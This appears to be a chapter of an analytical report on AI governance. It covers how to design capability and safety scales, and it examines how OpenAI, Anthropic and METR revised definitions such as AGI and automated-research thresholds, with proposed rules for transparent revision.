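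### Choosing a design

A company or regulator can choose between one scale, two separate scales and two linked ones by working through five questions in order.

1. *What will happen when a system reaches each level?* If nothing will, the scale is a ladder and there is no conflict to resolve. If the consequence concerns money or time, a sum or a date may work better than a level of AI.
2. *Do the description and the danger concern the same ability?* A scale of skill at cyberattacks can describe progress in that field and also trigger protections. A scale that averages many abilities can't safely do both.
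3. *How much evidence does each use need?* If the historical record needs a probability above 50% and the safeguards need 1%, each level needs at least two statuses, with a separate decision for each.
4. *Who gains from the verdict?* If the assessors or their employer would gain or lose a lot, outsiders should make or review the decision. It may also help to replace one heavy consequence with several smaller ones.
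5. *Does the general level help to find dangerous models?* The designer can take past models that turned out to need safeguards and check whether the general measure would have sent every one of them for closer tests.

| Answers | Design |
|---|---|
| same ability, similar need for evidence, mild consequences | one scale |
| same ability, different need for evidence | one set of definitions, with "possible" and "confirmed" as separate decisions |
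| different abilities, and the general level would miss many dangerous models | two separate scales |
| different abilities, but dangerous models usually have a high general level | two linked scales, with tests as the only link |

A single scale would work for a company's internal cybersecurity ladder if each level only determined how soon to test the next model, because a mistake would lead to just one extra round of tests. Separate scales make sense for models that design proteins, since their general intelligence is almost no guide to how dangerous they are.

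For general-purpose models such as Astra, linked scales are usually the best choice. Greater general ability is a useful warning that a model may be able to do many things its predecessor could not, but it doesn't show which of them are dangerous. The link should run only from the progress scale to the safety scale. A high general level can be a reason to add tests, but a low level should never exempt a specialized model from them. A safeguard adopted because of doubt should never count as evidence that a model has reached a milestone.

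## Changing definitions without losing comparability

Companies and regulators will eventually want to change the definitions in any scale they choose, because models improve, tests turn out to have flaws, and researchers learn more about the dangers. A fixed scale would soon be useless, but each revision makes it harder to compare this year's verdicts with last year's.

People change a definition for three main reasons:

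- *To correct a bad proxy.* The aim stays the same, but the test turns out to measure something else.
- *To respond to new knowledge.* Researchers may learn, for example, that an ability is less dangerous than they thought.
- *To move a line because a model has neared it.* Nothing has changed except that the old line has become inconvenient.

The edited text can look the same whether a company is fixing a bad proxy, responding to new knowledge or moving a line for convenience, so outsiders need other evidence. If a proxy is bad, someone can point to a counterexample, such as a system that passes the test but plainly lacks the ability. New knowledge comes from outside the model's scores, such as from a study of how attackers work, and would justify the change even if no model were close to the line. When a company moves a line for convenience, the change tends to reverse the verdict on its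 newest model, and the company's other changes tend to shift thresholds in the same direction. If honest corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten a threshold, the chance of five loosenings in a row would be only 1 in 32.

The timing of a change is weak evidence of the reason for it, because people often discover what is wrong with a threshold when they first have to apply it. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Its stated reason was that it feared jailbreaks more than theft. Karnofsky has since said that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, and readers can't tell from the edited footnote alone which one led to the change.

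### How the meaning of AGI has shifted

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Later descriptions from OpenAI's leaders set different requirements. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote of systems generally smarter than humans, without mentioning autonomy or work. Two years later he called AGI a weakly defined term and described it roughly as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. By that description, a system only has to match people, and "many" fields can be far fewer than most. In August 2025 he said the term was not very useful because people use it in so many ways. A year later, Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI "era", a term that sets no threshold for a system to meet.

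A system could fit the 2025 description years before it met the charter's definition. None of these statements pointed to a system that met the charter's definition but shouldn't count as AGI, so they don't look like corrections of a bad proxy. The statements were informal remarks, not official revisions, so it is hard to show that anyone changed the definition on purpose. Altman's complaint is a fair reason to stop using the term, but it doesn't justify giving the term an easier meaning.

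Others have made the standard harder. Ben Goertzel now looks for a creative spark, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for systems that keep their goals over long periods. The scope has also changed. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term for systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, but many recent definitions, including the one in Levels of AGI, leave out physical work. Definitions now differ enough that people on each side can find one that supports them.

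### The AI effect

Some of the harder standards are examples of the *AI effect*, in which tasks stop counting as intelligence once machines can do them. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

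Chess is the best-known case. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to do something else. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could only play chess, and few people concluded that machines had become intelligent.

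This change is justifiable, even though it looks like moving a line because a machine has reached it. Among people, skill at chess usually comes with an ability to concentrate, plan and learn, so a chess result is evidence of a person's other abilities. Deep Blue, which engineers had built only for chess, lacked those other abilities and so showed that chess was a bad proxy for them.

Researchers can also look for counterexamples by experiment. The Winograd schema challenge, proposed in 2011, tests common sense with questions such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." By 2019 the best programs answered about 90% correctly. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a much larger set of similar questions and filtered out those that a program could answer from word associations. On the new set, the best program scored 79% and people scored 94%. The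 gap was evidence that high scores on the old test partly reflected its wording.

The defence works only for someone who can say what the test was meant to measure. A critic who dismissed Deep Blue because it couldn't learn another game should have been more impressed by AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. If critics name a new missing ability each time a machine gains the last one, no result could satisfy them. A panel can avoid this problem by fixing its criteria in advance.

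### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has publicly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times as its models approached it. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy split an earlier threshold into a lower one for doing an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. The table shows how Anthropic changed the acceleration threshold.

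| Version | Words that changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling", meaning two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | to clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "a model could compress" two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | double "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" | readers could take version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
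| 3.4, July 2026 | also double "the fastest rate of extended progress"; greater acceleration "seems likely", where 3.1 had "could" | AI might only be offsetting a slowdown |

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models. From version 3.1 on, a company whose models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

#### One case under four wordings

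Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied annual gains of 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from more efficient training methods and 3-fold from improvements after training. Fitting two years of such progress into one would mean growth of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

In the hypothetical case, progress has always run at 35-fold a year. Chips then become scarce, and without AI's help progress would fall to half its old speed, or about 6-fold a year (√35). AI makes up the whole loss, so progress stays at 35-fold a year, even though AI can't yet replace the company's whole research staff.

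| Version | Pace to double | Growth needed in a year | Acceleration test met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 35-fold, the 2018–2024 average | about 1,200-fold | no |
| 3.0 | the same, or researchers' productivity | about 1,200-fold, or none stated | no on one reading, probably yes on the other |
| 3.1 | 6-fold, the pace without AI | 35-fold | probably yes |
| 3.4 | both 6-fold and 35-fold | about 1,200-fold | no |

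In a little over 15 months, the verdict on the same facts went from no to unclear to probably yes and back to no. The verdict under version 3.1 is only "probably yes" because someone could argue that a constant pace is not a sign of greater acceleration to come.

When Anthropic published version 3.4, it addressed the case in which AI only cancels out a slowdown, so the trend may continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. The company also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change is a reasonable correction of a proxy that fails in the hypothetical case.

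But the older wording would have caught the fact that AI already provides half of all progress in the hypothetical case. This matters because if chips became plentiful again and AI's contribution stayed the same size, the pace would jump to one and a half times the old rate, leaving no time to prepare new safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the version 3.1 wording as an alert threshold below the new one. Its policy already mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

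#### Correction or convenience

The July change could only loosen the threshold. Progress that meets the acceleration test in version 3.4 has to satisfy everything in version 3.1 and more, so no company could cross the new threshold before the old one. The change took effect when models were close to the threshold, a week before the July 15 cutoff date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold.

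Later events make it less likely that Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid meeting the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, four months after the change, the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The new determination is hard to compare with earlier ones because it depends on a forecast. The day before, Anthropic had written, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the earlier one concerns a single model and the new one concerns the company's future pace. Outsiders can't check the forecast, which is among the material Anthropic kept METR from publishing. A record of threshold crossings should therefore state whether each was observed or forecast.

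The baseline is another source of drift. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 uses the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, and the company has to decide which years qualify. Zinner notes that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the faster progress of 2025 had come from causes other than AI. Suppose the pace in 2025 was one and a half times the older average. The same threshold wording, a doubling of the baseline, would then mean three times the older average if 2025 is included and only twice if it isn't.

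The removal of Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold was the most abrupt change and the least explained. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0, published two weeks later, no longer included it. The removal probably made little practical difference. A model that crossed the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from misalignment. Anthropic had already promised reports on sabotage risk for stronger models, and version 3.0 covers that risk under a separate threshold. But outsiders can no longer tell when Anthropic's models crossed the old threshold. Anthropic could have preserved that information by continuing to report whether its models had crossed it.

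### What drift does to a ladder and to a trigger

When the definition behind a ladder changes, the ladder loses its time series. Suppose its maintainers replace an old test with a harder one between 2025 and 2026:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2025 | 60 | 40 |
| Best model of 2026 | 75 | 60 |

If they publish only the old score for 2025 and the new score for 2026, both are 60 and progress seems to have stopped. Publishing the old and new scores for each year lets readers see that the newer model is better on either test.

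Changing a measure can make progress look faster. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In its 2026 update, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and estimated much faster progress. To learn how much of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the models, researchers have to score the same models on both sets of tasks.

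A trigger can still work after a break in its historical record, because a company only needs to know what to do now. But it becomes less effective when people stop expecting the company to follow it. If the required safeguards would be a much greater burden than the embarrassment and board time involved in rewriting the trigger, the company has a reason to rewrite it. Its staff will expect this and may not start building the safeguards early, so the trigger can lose much of its effect before any model reaches it.

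In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its risk scale. This barely affected the scale's use as a trigger for safeguards, because the two levels had not affected OpenAI's decisions, but the scale lost a good deal of its value as a description of progress. OpenAI had rated the biological risk from GPT-4o as Low and that from its later model o1 as Medium. On the new scale both models are below High, so the increase in risk between them is no longer visible.

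### Karnofsky's defence of revision

Karnofsky thinks people are too suspicious of changes to safety policies. He always regarded Anthropic's first policy as a draft to improve, and was frustrated that others treated it as sacred. AI changes fast, and a company that binds itself to a mistaken rule may have to spend effort on safeguards that do little good. If people treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will also be afraid to admit mistakes. He wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad.

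He wants revision to take effort. He says he began pushing for the 2026 rewrite in February 2025, and that it took a year of work. He also argues that it was better to change the policy openly and early than to abandon it once a model had reached the threshold, which would have taught competitors that such promises don't hold under pressure.

His critics answer that people had relied on the old promises. One reported that Anthropic employees routinely described the policy as a firm commitment and urged outsiders to hold the company to it. The text always allowed revision, but people who trusted those assurances expected more than the text guaranteed. Another critic, writing about an earlier change, asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that it has a defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose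 changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Karnofsky is right that some commitments turn out to be mistakes, and the offset case is a small example. But the company holds most of the evidence, so outsiders often can't check its reasons for a change, and they can reasonably presume that a company loosening its own rules is serving its own interests. Anthropic's process doesn't remove that presumption, since everyone in it belongs to the company or to a body the company set up. A company can overcome the presumption by publishing the evidence for a change, or by delaying the change so that it doesn't benefit immediately.

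### Rules for revision

*Every version should have a date, and every verdict should include the version used.* "Met the automated research threshold" is ambiguous without the version and the basis for the verdict, as in "met the threshold in version 3.4, based on a forecast." Anthropic keeps its old policies on a public page, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does the same for its safety goals. It preserves the February 2026 wording of the goal on finding jailbreaks, which the company completed in October, so readers can compare the result with the original promise.

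*Publish redlines, with a reason for each change to a threshold.* A redline is a copy that marks every added and deleted word. Zinner found changes in Anthropic's filings by comparing dated versions. On November 2, for example, the company added that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Redlines work less well for a complete rewrite, because almost every line is new. In May 2026 Anthropic's page offered them for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0. A rewrite needs a table listing each old threshold beside its replacement, or stating that it has none. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers can find them next to the verdicts they affect.

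It helps to test a definition's wording on hypothetical cases before adopting it. If Anthropic had published its answer to the offset case with version 3.0, readers would have known whether it meant overall progress or researchers' productivity. Five or six cases close to the threshold would probably expose most ambiguities, and they take very little effort to write.

Maintainers should keep a few models from different years available, along with their test transcripts, and apply each new definition to them. They need several because a harder test may lower a weak model's score much more than a strong model's. Rescoring matters most when a revision makes a threshold looser in one respect and stricter in another. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons to cover harm comparable to COVID-19, where an earlier version required harm far beyond it. It also began to require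 that a model replace scarce experts, where "significantly help" had been enough. A model could meet either version without meeting the other, so the new result can't be inferred from the old one.

When a ladder's definition changes, its maintainers can publish results under both the old and new definitions for a year. This overlap lets readers connect the two series. METR (2026) did something similar when it revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It kept both the original and the updated review public, each with an appendix listing the differences. When the definition of a safeguard trigger changes, the company should follow whichever version requires more safeguards until the overlap ends.

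A company can tighten a trigger at once, but a looser version should apply only to models whose training starts after the change is published. The company then can't escape a safeguard on a finished model by editing its policy. Anthropic has moved slightly the other way. In 2025 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, and it now promises to publish them by the day they take effect. A delay may force a company to keep a pointless safeguard for some months, which is tolerable if the safeguard is a filter. If it is a long pause, an independent reviewer could shorten the delay after examining the evidence.
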